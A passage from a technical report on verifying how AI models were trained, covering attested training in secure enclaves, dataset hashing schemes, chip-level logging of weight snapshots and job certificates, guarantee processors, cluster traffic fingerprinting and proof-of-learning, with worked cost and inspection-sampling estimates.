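Chantasantitam and colleagues checked the exchange of messages with Tamarin, a tool that searches for any sequence of steps an attacker could use to break a protocol. It found none. The check assumes that the processor, the GPU and the approved software behave properly, so it does not cover bugs in the training program. The design also does not address physical attacks, such as tapping the memory connections, which is a serious limitation when the Prover owns the machines.

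### The gap between measuring data and using it

If the training program hashes a file on disk and later reads it again for training, the Prover, who controls the disk, can swap the file in between. The hash is correct and the signature is valid, but the model has learned from different data. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use attack.

The simplest defence is to read each file once into the TEE's protected memory and hash it as it loads. Training then uses the copy in memory, which the Prover cannot alter. Laminator does this by replacing the standard Python function that opens files. For a large directory, it can check each file against a list of expected hashes. The files then need not all be in memory at once, and one short hash of the list represents them all.

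Training programs for language models often do something less convenient. They leave the dataset on disk and fetch individual records in random order as they need them. An ordinary hash depends on the order of its input, so the same data would give a different result on every run. PAL\*M instead uses an **incremental multiset hash**, which gives the same result in any order. The program hashes each record together with its position number and multiplies the results, keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime q:

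H = h(record 1, 1) × h(record 2, 2) × … × h(record n, n) mod q

Take three records, A, B and C, whose hashes with their position numbers are 17, 42 and 58, and let q be 101.

- If the program reads A, B, C, then 17 × 42 = 714, which leaves 7, and 7 × 58 = 406, which leaves 2.
- If it reads C, A, B, then 58 × 17 = 986, which leaves 77, and 77 × 42 = 3,234, which again leaves 2.
- If the Prover swaps B for a record whose hash is 43, then 17 × 43 = 731, which leaves 24, and 24 × 58 = 1,392, which leaves 79.
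- If the Prover supplies A again in place of B, the program hashes A with position number 2, which gives a new value, say 30. Then 17 × 30 = 510, which leaves 5, and 5 × 58 = 290, which leaves 88.

With a prime this small, a cheater would soon find a wrong set of records that also gives 2. PAL\*M uses a 2,048-bit prime, which has more than 600 digits, to make this infeasible.

The position numbers keep the Prover from reordering the data undetected, since the order can affect what the model learns. For example, the Prover's disk could return C when the program asks for record 1, and later return A for record 3. Without position numbers, the product would be unchanged. With them, the program hashes "C, 1" and "A, 3" instead of "A, 1" and "C, 3", so the product changes.

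The final value does not record the order the program chose. Anyone who wants to repeat part of the run needs that order, so the settings file should include the random seed the program uses to generate it.

PAL\*M's method also requires the program to read every record exactly once. Real runs often stop before the end of the data or go through the best parts several times. For these cases, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree, in which the program hashes the records, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single value remains. It can then check any record separately against that value, which takes one hash per level of the tree. A dataset of eight billion records needs about 33 levels.

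### What the hashing costs

Chantasantitam and colleagues trained GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model, on BookCorpus, a collection of novels. Without hashing or attestation, training took about 401 minutes on the same protected machine. Hashing and attestation added only about three seconds when the dataset fitted in memory. When the program fetched records from disk and used the multiset hash, the overhead was 24 minutes, or 5.6% of the total time including that overhead.

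They also fine-tuned three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, which means training finished models a little further on a special dataset. The overhead was at most 0.2% with the data in memory and 2.3% with the data on disk. For preprocessing the dataset and counting its attributes, the multiset hash made up around 40% of the total time because these jobs take so little computation. However, they need to run only once per dataset.

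All of this overhead is on top of the slowdown from confidential computing, because the comparison machine was also running in that mode. The tests used only one GPU, so they don't measure traffic between GPUs.

The invented developer's dataset is far larger, but an ordinary hash of it is still cheap:

- 8.3 trillion tokens × 4 bytes ≈ 33 terabytes
- 33 terabytes ÷ 1 gigabyte a second ≈ 33,000 seconds, or about nine hours

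That is nine hours for one machine, against a run of 71 days on 512 machines. The multiset hash is slower because each record costs about 2.4 milliseconds of a processor core's time, whatever the job. With records of 1,024 tokens, as in the GPT-2 test:

- 8.3 trillion ÷ 1,024 ≈ 8.1 billion records
- 8.1 billion × 2.44 milliseconds ≈ 20 million seconds, or about 229 days for one core

Spread over one core per accelerator, this takes about 80 minutes per core, so hashing isn't the obstacle. Chantasantitam and colleagues also tried a version based on elliptic-curve cryptography, which reduced the measurement overhead by 47% in one test. They recommend it only for public data, because its timing depends on the data.

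### Whole pipelines, and hashing on the GPU

A finished model depends on more than one training job. Developers collect and clean the data, then train, fine-tune, test and deploy the model, and different companies may do different parts. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), from Intel Labs, describes a system for recording the whole sequence. At each step, software in a TEE hashes the inputs and outputs, notes the state of the machine and signs a record. The record also contains hashes of the records for its inputs, so a Verifier can follow the chain from the deployed model back to the raw data.

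Atlas sends these records to a transparency log, a public or shared list where anyone with permission can add entries but nobody can remove one unnoticed. This makes it harder for a Prover to generate several histories for a model and later pick the most flattering. But the Verifier has to trust the log's operator to store the correct reference values.

Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas by fine-tuning two language models, BERT and a model that ranks search results. They report a training overhead under 8% but call their tests preliminary. The prototype attests the CPU but not the GPU. Chantasantitam and colleagues add that Atlas hashes whole files, so when a program later fetches records at random, the data could have changed since it was hashed.

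*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) loads a model or dataset into GPU memory and hashes it there, just before use. It is meant to counter attackers who tamper with files that honest people download. Its fastest method was up to 269 times as fast as hashing on a CPU, but that figure is for SHA-3. For SHA-256, which modern CPUs have special instructions to compute, the same GPU was at most about 30 times as fast. For shuffled data, Sentry uses a lattice hash, which resembles PAL\*M's multiset hash but adds where PAL\*M multiplies. Its values are only 64 bytes long, and hashes built by addition are easier to attack than ordinary ones of the same length, so a cryptographer should examine this choice before a Verifier relies on it.

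Sentry provides little protection against a dishonest Prover, who could sign one dataset with it and train on another. Gan and Ghodsi assume that whoever runs Sentry is secure, and they did not run it in a TEE. They suggest combining it with confidential GPUs. However, part of Sentry's appeal is that data can go straight into GPU memory without passing through the CPU, and confidential computing mode currently blocks such transfers between machines.

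Two of the Atlas researchers, Spoczynski and Melara (2025), propose a similar design for Intel GPUs in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*. They note that hashing a 100-gigabyte model on a CPU can take several minutes, and that an attacker could alter the model after that check but before it reaches the GPU. They have written the GPU hashing code, but list hardware attestation as a future feature that depends on Intel's TDX Connect. They also claim to check a gigabyte in under a millisecond, which seems optimistic because a GPU needs a full millisecond just to read a gigabyte at the memory speed they cite, a terabyte a second.

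| System | What it signs | Where it hashes | GPU attested | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laminator | Dataset, architecture, settings and weights of a training job | Processor's TEE | No GPU used | At most 0.32% of training time |
| PAL\*M | The same, plus tokenizer and GPU attestation | Processor's TEE | Yes | 0.014% with data in memory, 5.6% with data on disk |
| Atlas | Inputs, outputs and machine state at every pipeline step | Processor's TEE | No | Under 8% of training time |
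| Sentry | Models and datasets, but not the training | GPU | No | 9 to 38 milliseconds to sign a model once hashed |
| Intel's GPU hashing | Model files | GPU | Planned | Signing in "seconds" instead of minutes |

PAL\*M comes closest to what the Verifier needs when the Prover may cheat. Hashing on the GPU is useful when the weights change often, as in reinforcement learning (discussed below).

Companies also offer tools in this area. EQTY's Lineage Explorer shows how datasets, checkpoints and settings are related, so that developers can trace a model's history. According to Spoczynski and colleagues, it doesn't cryptographically guarantee that the files are authentic and relies mostly on manually collected information. Their own system competes with it, so their assessment is not neutral. Mithril Security's AICert is meant to bind a model's weights to its data and code using a security chip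 in the server. Lucid Computing is better known for verifying where chips are. Before accepting a certificate from any of these companies, a Verifier should ask to see the measured program and the results of outsiders' attempts to break the system. Duddu and colleagues have published Laminator's code, so anyone can at least repeat their tests.

### Code that loads more code

A measurement covers only the software present when the TEE took it, but training programs tend to add more later. While running, they import libraries, download updates and generate routines for the particular GPU. Sentry, for example, compiles its GPU code at run time. A checkpoint can also bring in code, because files in the older PyTorch format for saved models can contain instructions that Python executes when it loads them.

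Gramine, the software that lets Laminator run ordinary Python programs in a TEE, partly addresses this problem by sorting files into two lists. It hashes "trusted" files in advance and refuses to open them if they have changed. The program can also open "allowed" files, which Gramine does not check. The lists form part of the measurement, so a Verifier can see what the Prover has left unchecked. If the allowed list contains a folder of code libraries, the measurement of the main program is nearly worthless, because the Prover can change the libraries without changing the measurement.

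A stricter arrangement would put all the code into the measured image, block internet access during training, and make the program hash every other input it reads. The inspector should also read the settings file closely, because a harmless-looking setting might be the address of a second dataset.

The inspector reads source code, but the processor measures the compiled version that the machine runs. Compiling the same source twice often gives slightly different files because compilers insert dates, folder names and other incidental details. The files' hashes differ completely, and the inspector cannot tell from them whether the cause is a harmless date or a back door. A reproducible build removes these details, so anyone who compiles the source gets an identical file and can compare its hash with the processor's measurement.

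Spoczynski and Melara point out that random processes and hardware-specific optimisation make reproducible builds harder for AI software. A developer that can't make its build reproducible could compile the code inside a TEE that signs hashes of both the source and the result. The Verifier must then trust the compiler in that TEE. For software whose source code the manufacturer does not publish, such as much of a GPU's firmware, the Verifier has only the manufacturer's signature.

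### Restarts, changes and earlier models

Laminator and PAL\*M sign a proof of training after the job finishes. If a machine crashes on day 40 of the declared run, it loses everything in its protected memory, including the unfinished multiset hash. The developer can reload a checkpoint from disk, but the Prover controls the disk and could have changed the checkpoint.

The developer can avoid this by dividing the run into short segments, each with its own signed statement. A statement would contain hashes of the starting checkpoint, the data, the code and settings, and the final checkpoint. The Verifier then checks that each segment's starting checkpoint has the same hash as the previous segment's final checkpoint. PAL\*M's fine-tuning attestation already has this form, since it includes hashes of the model before and after.

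The declared run would have about 1,704 hourly segments. Each checkpoint has to contain everything that affects later training, not only the weights. For a common training method, that is a more precise copy of each weight and two running averages, which together take 12 bytes per weight. A checkpoint for 200 billion weights is therefore 2.4 terabytes. Split between 512 machines, each machine would have 4.7 gigabytes to hash, which would take about five seconds per hour.

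Segments also let developers record changes. During a run of several months, they adjust settings, fix bugs and replace parts of the data. Each change produces a different hash in the next statement, and someone has to approve the new version. If engineers fix a fault overnight, they will not want to leave 4,096 accelerators idle until an inspector is available. They could continue and submit the change for inspection later, but they would risk having to discard the work done since the change if the inspector rejected it.

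Sometimes training goes wrong and the developer goes back to a checkpoint from the previous day. The chain from random weights to the finished model is complete without the discarded day, so the claim of origin is unaffected. But that day's training still used compute, and a developer under a legal cap on compute might prefer to leave it out. An append-only log like Atlas's would help if the machines had to register each segment before starting it.

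A run that starts from an earlier model raises a more serious problem. When Chantasantitam and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, their attestation could identify the exact file they started from but could not show what data Meta had trained the model on. A dishonest developer could exploit this by training on pirated novels for 60 days without keeping any evidence, then calling the result an "earlier model" and attesting only the last 11 days.

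To rule this out, the Verifier needs a chain that goes back to random weights. The attested program itself should generate those weights from a recorded seed in the first segment. If the earlier model came from another company without attestations, the claim of origin covers only the training that followed, and the Prover should say so.

### Data that does not exist before the run

In January the invented developer could hand over a hash of its text dataset before training began. It can't do this for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The data for this stage is mostly the model's own attempts, which depend on weights that don't exist yet.

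The developer can still hash the tasks, the scoring program, the starting weights and the rules for generating attempts in advance. The attested machines have to record the rest as they produce it. PAL\*M's proof of inference is a suitable building block because it contains signed hashes of a question, the model and tokenizer, and the answer. The training program could then refuse any attempt that lacks a valid signature from an approved machine.

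Nearly all the time the proof adds is spent hashing the model, which happens once per session. On Llama-3.1-8B, a single question took 43 seconds with the proof and 15 without, while a session of 50 questions took 256 seconds with it and 227 without. Duddu and colleagues also made signing faster. They had the TEE create a new signing key, attested that key once, and used it for all later answers. Each signature then took at most about 5 milliseconds, compared with 23 to 32 for a full attestation.

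In reinforcement learning, though, the model changes after every update, so its hash soon goes out of date. Hashing 400 gigabytes of weights on one machine at 1 gigabyte a second would take almost seven minutes. Hashing on the GPU would be faster, because the weights are already there and many cores can work on them at once. Alternatively, the machines that train the model and those that generate attempts could form one attested group with encrypted connections. They could then identify each set of weights by a version number and hash it only occasionally.

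Even complete records of this kind do not show whether the data were acceptable. During its attempts, a model may search the web, run other software or receive scores from human raters, all outside the TEE. The machine can hash the data it receives but cannot prove where they came from, so a developer could feed in the pirated novels disguised as search results. Since the Verifier cannot approve such data beforehand, the developer must store all of them for an auditor or agreed program to examine afterwards.

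### Joining 512 machines into one statement

PAL\*M's prototype has one protected machine with one GPU, while the declared run needs 512 machines with eight GPUs each. Hashing the dataset across many machines is easy, because each machine can hash its own share and the results can be combined. In the toy example, suppose one machine reads A and C and gets 77, while another reads B and gets 42. Multiplying 77 by 42 and taking the remainder gives 2, the value for the whole dataset.

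The weights are harder to tie to the attested machines, because no machine computes them alone. After every batch, the machines combine their corrections over the network and all of them apply the result. An unapproved machine could join this exchange and contribute corrections computed from pirated novels. The final model would then have learned from the novels, even though all 512 approved machines had correct hashes for their own data.

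The approved machines must therefore check one another before they exchange anything. Each one could verify its partners' attestations, set up encrypted connections with them, and include a hash of the full membership list in its signed statement. If all 512 machines checked one another, there would be 130,816 pairs to check. It would be simpler for one attested coordinator to check every machine and distribute the list. Each machine would then accept connections only from machines on the list. After a failure, the coordinator would issue a new list for the next segment.

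At the end of a segment, the coordinator could collect the 512 statements and check that they name the same code, settings and membership list, that the data shares add up to the expected dataset, and that the pieces of the final checkpoint fit together. It could then sign a statement with one hash that covers all the others. The Verifier would keep the separate statements in case it wanted to examine a particular machine.

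This makes the evidence easier to handle but more fragile. One machine with a stolen signing key or altered hardware could introduce false corrections into the shared weights, and the coordinator would sign the result. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave distributed training to future work for related reasons. They expect that hashes of separate parts of the data can be combined, but say that corrupted machines and the complexity of checking so many statements need further study.

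## Having the chips log what they run

A signed proof of training covers only the jobs for which the developer requests a signature. A developer can train a second model in secret by running ordinary software without requesting a signature. For the Verifier to learn of that run, something has to record the chips' work whether or not their owner agrees. In 2023, Shavit proposed that the accelerators keep this record themselves. Later designs move some or all of the logging to other hardware because accelerators are hard to trust.

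### Snapshots of the weights

The piece of the model that an accelerator holds during training consists of millions or billions of numbers, and no other run would arrive at the same ones by chance. A copy of it therefore works as a fingerprint of the run. Shavit's scheme collects these fingerprints, called weight snapshots, as follows:

1. At every clock cycle, the chip's firmware has a tiny chance of interrupting whatever the chip is doing. In Shavit's calculations this happens about once every ten days.
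2. The firmware freezes the chip for a moment, finds the weights in its memory and hashes them.
3. It sends a copy of the weights to the host processor, and the Prover stores the copy on its own disks.
4. It writes the hash to permanent memory on the chip that only the firmware can change. Alternatively, it signs the hash and sends it to a server that the Verifier trusts, and the chip stays frozen until the server confirms receipt.
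5. From time to time, the Prover reports the logged hashes. With each one it supplies hashes of a training transcript, the record of settings, random seed, ordered data and checkpoints that is supposed to explain the snapshot.
6. The Verifier picks chips at random from a list of all the Prover's chips. An inspector confirms each chip's serial number, reads its log and looks for signs of tampering.
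7. For each snapshot found, the Prover has to produce the stored weights and the transcript inside a trusted cluster. The Verifier then tests whether that training would have led to those weights.

A Prover hiding a training run can reveal it by handing over the true transcript, submit a false transcript, or leave the snapshot unexplained, which would count against the Prover.

Keeping the hashes on the chip suits data centres with no outside connection. If the hashes go to a server, the Verifier has all of them immediately and needs inspections only to catch tampering.

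The firmware has to take its snapshots at random moments because the Prover could prepare for scheduled ones. In the calculation above, each chip in the declared run holds only 6.25 gigabytes of weights, so if the snapshot came at midnight, the Prover could load a harmless model a second or two earlier and put the real one back afterwards. A Verifier's server also cannot simply tell the chips when to take a snapshot, because the Prover would see the signal and could swap the weights before passing it on.

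Shavit gives no measured cost, but the running example allows an estimate:

- 4,096 chips × 0.1 snapshots a day × 71 days ≈ 29,000 snapshots
- 29,000 × 6.25 gigabytes ≈ 180 terabytes of stored weights
- 29,000 × 32 bytes ≈ 0.9 megabytes of hashes

Each chip would need to store only about seven hashes. Lost time matters more than storage, because the chips in a training run work in step and all of them may have to wait while one is frozen for a snapshot. With about 410 snapshots a day, each taking 0.6 seconds to copy the weights over a 10-gigabyte-a-second channel, the run would lose about four minutes a day, or 0.3% of its time.

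### Finding the weights, and jobs that have none

Different training programs put the weights in different parts of memory, so the firmware cannot copy a fixed range of addresses. Shavit suggests that the Prover could say where the weights are. The firmware would then log that region together with a copy of the compiled program, and an inspector would compare the program with its source code to confirm that the program kept its weights there. A stricter option is to have a server that the Verifier trusts check and sign every program before the firmware will run it, much as Apple does with iPhone apps. Engineers who change their code several times a day would probably object to this.

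Copying the entire memory would only postpone the problem, because the inspector would still have to work out which of the numbers were weights. If each accelerator had 183 gigabytes of memory, like a B200, the declared run would produce 5.3 petabytes of snapshots. A large data centre could afford the disks, but each snapshot would freeze the run for about 18 seconds, and the run would lose almost 9% of its time.

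A harder problem is that people also use accelerators for climate models and other scientific work. Shavit knows of no straightforward way for the firmware to distinguish these jobs from training. Serving a finished model to customers is the easiest use to identify, since the model's weights are in memory and the Verifier can match a snapshot to a declared model. For other jobs, all chips could occasionally log their code and memory, and inspectors could determine later which ones had been training.

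Until such a method works, some chips have to be exempt, and Shavit would also like to exempt some used for teaching and small experiments. The guarantee then covers only the chips that are still monitored. If the hypothetical developer exempted 5,000 of its 100,000 accelerators for climate research, it could secretly repeat the whole declared run on them. Shavit suggests restricting the connections between exempt chips so that they can't train a large model together, but he leaves open how the Verifier would confirm the wiring.

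The Prover has to keep transcripts for every training job on the monitored chips, even small experiments, because a piece of a model does not show how large the run was.

The scheme also depends on the Prover running the logging firmware. Secure boot would block firmware the Prover wrote, but it would accept older versions without logging that manufacturers have already signed, so the chip must refuse to downgrade. A Prover could also delay installing the new version until the day before an inspection, so the chips would need to attest that they are running it much earlier. Nvidia has restricted customers through firmware before, when it limited cryptocurrency mining on some of its GPUs.

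### How many chips to inspect

One snapshot from a forbidden run is enough to expose it, and a large run leaves snapshots on thousands of chips. The Verifier therefore needs to inspect only a sample. Shavit's formula gives the size of that sample:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − (H ÷ (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm)))] × Tm ÷ T

- s is the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period.
- p is the desired chance of catching the run.
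- H is the size of the run in operations.
- a is the number of operations one chip performs per day.
- T is the length of the run in days.
- C is the number of chips the Prover owns.
- f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day.
- Tm is the length of a monitoring period in days.
- ln is the natural logarithm, and e is about 2.718.

H ÷ (a × T) is the number of chips the run needs. Dividing it by C gives the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part. The term 1 − e^(−f × Tm) is the chance that a participating chip logged at least one snapshot during the period. Multiplying these two chances gives b, the chance that a single inspection finds evidence of the run. The chance that s inspections all miss is (1 − b)^s. Setting this equal to 1 − p and solving for s gives the part in square brackets. The factor Tm ÷ T is included because a long run spans several rounds of inspection,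 so each round can be smaller.

Suppose the invented developer had kept its run secret, and inspectors came once, at the end of the 71 days. T and Tm are then both 71:

- Chance that a chip took part: 4,096 ÷ 100,000 = 0.04096
- Chance that it logged a snapshot: 1 − e^(−7.1) ≈ 0.999
- Chance that one inspection finds a snapshot from the run: about 0.0409
- ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0409) ≈ 55.1, so the inspectors need 56 chips

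Inspectors would have a 90% chance of catching the run by checking 56 chips out of 100,000, and a 99% chance by checking 111.

This assumes that each chip performs 4×10^14 operations a second. Shavit more cautiously assumes that the Prover runs its chips at peak speed, because the run then needs fewer chips and is harder to find. At 10^15 operations a second, the run would fit on about 1,630 chips, and the inspectors would need 141.

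The Prover gains little by changing how many chips it uses and for how long. If it used half as many chips for twice as long, each inspection would be half as likely to pick one of them, but there would be twice as many inspections. Shavit finds that stretching out a run this way lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, even if the run takes 100 times as long. Using more chips for less time makes detection more likely. In the three-day version of the run on 95,904 accelerators, about a quarter of the chips would log anything, so nine inspections would be enough for a 90% chance of detection.

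When the rule is a cap on computation, an early snapshot does not prove a violation, because the Prover could have stopped training soon afterwards. Shavit therefore claims to catch only runs at least twice the size H in the formula. To enforce a cap of 10^25 operations, the Verifier would set H to 5×10^24.

Shavit also calculated how many inspections a Verifier would need each year to catch runs of various sizes. In two of his examples, with H100s at peak speed, 0.1 snapshots a day and a 90% chance of detection within 30 days, the numbers are:

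| Run to be caught | Operations | Inspections a year among 100,000 chips | Inspections a year among 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020 | 3.14×10^23 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| Projected model with 280 billion parameters | 9.9×10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |

The projected model is about as large as the declared run, and 771 inspections a year is manageable for a company with 100,000 accelerators. Catching a run the size of GPT-3 would require a number of inspections each year equal to a quarter of the chips in the fleet, which is hardly practical.

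The figures for 10 million chips cover the case of a government that spreads one secret run over several companies, so the Verifier has to treat all the world's chips as belonging to a single Prover. For a run of 10^25 operations on chips three times as fast as the H100, Shavit calculates about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can handle 1,000 chips a year, or about four per working day, this takes 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

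Ten million chips was more than five times the world's stock in 2022, but that figure is probably too low now. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023. The number of inspectors needed rises in proportion to the number of chips, so a worldwide scheme might need several hundred or a few thousand, which would be expensive but not unreasonable. This calculation excludes chips missing from the Verifier's list, which inspectors can never sample.

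### A certificate for every job

Baker and colleagues also keep the log on the chip, but theirs consists of signed certificates for whole jobs instead of snapshots at random moments. When the Prover loads a job, it declares in a fixed format whether the job is training or inference, and where in memory the weights and data will be. The chip's firmware and operating system then check whether the program behaves as declared. For instance, chips in a training run regularly exchange corrections to the weights, so numbers that aren't involved in these exchanges are unlikely to be the weights. The chip either performs the checks itself or signs a log for the Verifier to test later.

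The resulting certificate resembles a proof of training from Laminator or PAL\*M. The main difference is that secure boot would force the chip to run the certifying software, so the Prover could not run a job without creating a certificate.

The Prover might still delete a certificate before the Verifier saw it. Baker and colleagues propose four ways to prevent this, which a Verifier could combine:

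- The chip counts its certificates in storage that can only go up, for example by burning tiny fuses. If the counter stands at 312 and the Prover hands over 311 certificates, one is missing.
- The chip keeps the certificates in ordinary memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. At start-up, the Verifier gives the chip a password to keep in the same memory and later asks for it back. If the chip no longer has it, certificates may have gone too.
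- Each certificate records how many chip-hours the job took, and the Prover has to account for all its chips' time. Over 71 days, 100,000 chips have about 170 million hours to explain, of which the declared run used 7 million. Hiding a second run of the same size would leave a gap of 4%, which the developer might blame on repairs and idle time.
- The chip sends its certificates to the Verifier and restricts its own functions if no confirmation arrives in time.

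The counter looks like the best starting point because it needs little storage and would expose the loss of even one certificate. The last method would let the Verifier cripple the Prover's chips by withholding confirmations, which a foreign government would be reluctant to accept.

A limited open-source version of the certificates has existed since 2023, but the version that covers every job is still an outline. Like Shavit's scheme, it still lacks a way to recognise weights that the Prover has deliberately disguised. As in attested training, the chips would also have to check one another, in case the Prover had mixed in doctored ones.

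Baker and colleagues don't estimate what the software would cost, but they warn that current chips may be too insecure for it, in which case owners would have to replace them. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### A separate processor that watches the accelerator

Accelerators are complicated chips built for speed, and their designs are secret, so outsiders have trouble establishing that the logging works and has no back door. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, propose moving the logging to a small separate processor with a published design. They call the system a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. This "guarantee processor" monitors the accelerator, and a "secure enclosure" around both shows signs of any attempt to open it. The enclosure could also be designed to destroy the accelerator if someone broke in.

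For a system that third parties could build, they favour putting the guarantee processor on the network card that connects each server to the others. The card handles all traffic between servers and can in principle read the accelerator's memory directly. Engineers could also add it to existing machines without redesigning the GPU. However, Nvidia's confidential computing mode currently blocks such direct reads, and data that GPUs exchange within a server never reaches the card.

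The guarantee processor could take snapshots, as Shavit proposes, or log every operation that the accelerator performs on a block of data. It would repeat a random fraction of the calculations to check that the log is accurate, so it should ideally be as fast as one of the accelerator's own cores.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that an accelerator runs ten routines a second and that describing each takes a kilobyte. Over the declared run, the logs would total about 61 gigabytes per accelerator and 250 terabytes across all of them. Ten routines a second seems low, since GPUs often finish a routine within milliseconds. At 1,000 a second, each accelerator would produce about 6 terabytes of logs.

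If the Verifier only wants to know how much computation went into a model, a much smaller log is enough. Each guarantee processor keeps a list of accelerators and the number of operations each has performed. When one accelerator sends data to another, the list goes with it, and the receiver keeps the higher number for each entry.

A single running total would count some work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. B's total is now 3,000. If A added this to its own 2,000, it would get 5,000. If A instead keeps a list with a separate entry for each chip, it has 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. The list takes only about 30 megabytes for a million accelerators.

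A developer could try to reset the count by saving a half-trained model and loading it again as "data" for a new run. To prevent this, the guarantee processor could require an auditor's signature on the hash of any large file that enters the cluster, or proof that the file is several months old. In Petrie and Aarne's example, with a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a delay of three months, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 operations by restarting.

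The guarantee processor would keep the log in permanent memory, with room for several months of records. A smaller, better-protected memory would reveal any changes to the log, and the enclosure would show whether someone had tried to reach either memory. Auditors might open the log only after an incident, as investigators do with a flight recorder, or after a delay that protects the developer's latest secrets.

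Petrie and Aarne estimate that developing a working version would cost $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for the separate parts add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not including the work of integrating them. They think deployment could take two to four years if integration is easy. They guess that AI developers would normally tolerate a 1 to 2% increase in running costs, or 5% if a regulation required it. In 2025 they mentioned one existing prototype, which measures an accelerator's power use at high resolution. Its measurements could help show when a chip is working hard and on what type of job, but not which weights it holds.

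### Fingerprinting everything that enters and leaves

The guarantee processor still has to be a chip that both sides trust. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, try to do without one. They treat the cluster as a sealed box and record what crosses its boundary, so the accelerators need no special firmware, keys or logs.

All links to the outside world pass through a "Secure Gateway Device", which processes traffic in these steps:

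1. It overwrites fields in the packets' headers, such as port numbers, in which the Prover could hide messages. Where this requires random values, each party supplies half of the randomness, so neither can choose the result.
2. It releases the packets on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between them could also carry a message.
3. It hashes the contents of the packets and sends only the hashes to the Verifier.
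4. A passive splitter divides the light in that optical fibre and gives the Prover an identical copy, so the Prover can confirm that nothing else leaks out.

The Verifier keeps the hashes and the Prover keeps the contents. Later the Verifier picks some of the hashes, and the Prover must send the matching contents to a secure facility that repeats the computation. If the Prover misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching at least one of them.

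Because the hashes leave the building immediately, the Prover can't delete them. It can destroy the hashed contents, but then it can't answer the Verifier's challenge. Each hash must cover a reasonable amount of text, since a Verifier who received a hash for every token could identify each token by hashing the model's whole vocabulary.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage needed for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, as many as the invented developer owns. If all of them served customers at full speed and the data format were as wasteful as possible, the Prover would need 1,260 petabytes to store a year's traffic, and the Verifier would need 200 petabytes to store the hashes. The Prover's disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. A small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration device. So far, the group has only a software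 simulation, which processed about 39 megabits a second. A typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,600 times as much. However, others have built hardware that performs the individual steps fast enough.

The design suits inference better than training. For the declared run, most of the traffic would be the 33-terabyte dataset going in and the finished weights coming out. Timed hashes of both would be good evidence that this data reached the cluster before the model left, but they would not show what the chips did in between. Cankaya and colleagues say their device is meant to stop the results of secret work from getting out, not to stop the work itself. A developer that trained a secret model and used it only inside the building would have little to send through the device.

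A Prover may even be able to smuggle the model out through its answers to customers. Small differences between machines can change the words a language model chooses, so a checker has to tolerate some variation. A Prover can hide about 0.1 bits per token in that variation. With 100,000 accelerators each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that is 20 megabits a second, enough to leak a 400-gigabyte model in under two days. Cankaya and colleagues expect to prevent most of this leakage with software that makes a model's answers exactly repeatable. DeepSeek released such software for one of its large models in 2026.

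The sealed box also has to block signals. The Prover owns the building and could try to send them by radio or through the power lines, so the Verifier would have to monitor the site as well.

### What chips sold today can log

Some of the parts that these designs need are already on the market, but mostly those that identify a chip and its software.

| Function | Status |
|---|---|
| Running only firmware that the manufacturer has signed | Available on Nvidia's data-centre GPUs |
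| Signing a report of the firmware and settings | Available on the same GPUs; Huawei, Graphcore and Google have also built or announced forms of confidential computing |
| Counting operations and memory use | Counters exist, but Nvidia turns them off in confidential computing mode and leaves them out of its attestation reports |
| Signing hashes of a job's data, code and weights | Research prototypes using existing processors, when the Prover chooses to run them |
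| Logging random snapshots of the weights | Proposed |
| Certifying every job, with protection against deletion | Proposed |
| Logging by a separate guarantee processor | Proposed, with a prototype for power measurements |
| Hashing all traffic in and out of a cluster | Simulated in software |

A buyer of these accelerators therefore gets no log of which models were trained on them. The quickest way to add one would be a firmware update. Petrie and Aarne report that each Nvidia GPU contains an estimated 10 to 40 small processors for housekeeping tasks, and that one of them can access everything on the chip, including its memory. That processor might be able to take Shavit's snapshots. However, only Nvidia could sign the update, so the Verifier would have to trust Nvidia that the logging worked.

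Building the logging into new chips would make it harder to remove but would take much longer. Petrie and Aarne expect manufacturers to need one to four years to change their designs, and older chips to remain useful for leading models for 2.7 to 3.9 years after that. If a manufacturer had started in April 2025, when they published these figures, chips with built-in logging would replace the older ones between 2029 and 2033.

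## Checking a training log by recomputing parts of it

A chip's log shows at most which weights were in its memory at a given moment. The Prover supplies a training transcript to explain how those weights were produced, but the transcript could be false. For example, a developer might train on pirated novels, let the chips log the real weights, and then submit a transcript that lists only licensed text. The log is useful only if the Verifier has a test that such a transcript would fail.

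Shavit gives four reasons why retraining the model from the transcript and comparing the weights doesn't work as a check on a whole run. The Prover won't want to show anyone its data and weights, so he moves the test into a trusted cluster. Repeating everything would take as much compute as the original, which for the declared run means another 71 days on 4,096 accelerators. Small hardware effects would make even an honest repetition drift away from the first run. Finally, the Prover may be able to invent a second transcript that leads to the same weights.

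### Proof-of-learning

Most work on this problem starts from a method that Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, designed for disputes over ownership. A thief who steals a finished model has the same weights as the developer, but only the developer has the records of how they came about. To test those records, the Verifier reruns small parts of the training:

1. During training, the Prover saves a checkpoint every k updates, along with the settings and the order of the data.
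2. The Verifier checks that the first checkpoint looks random, as starting weights should.
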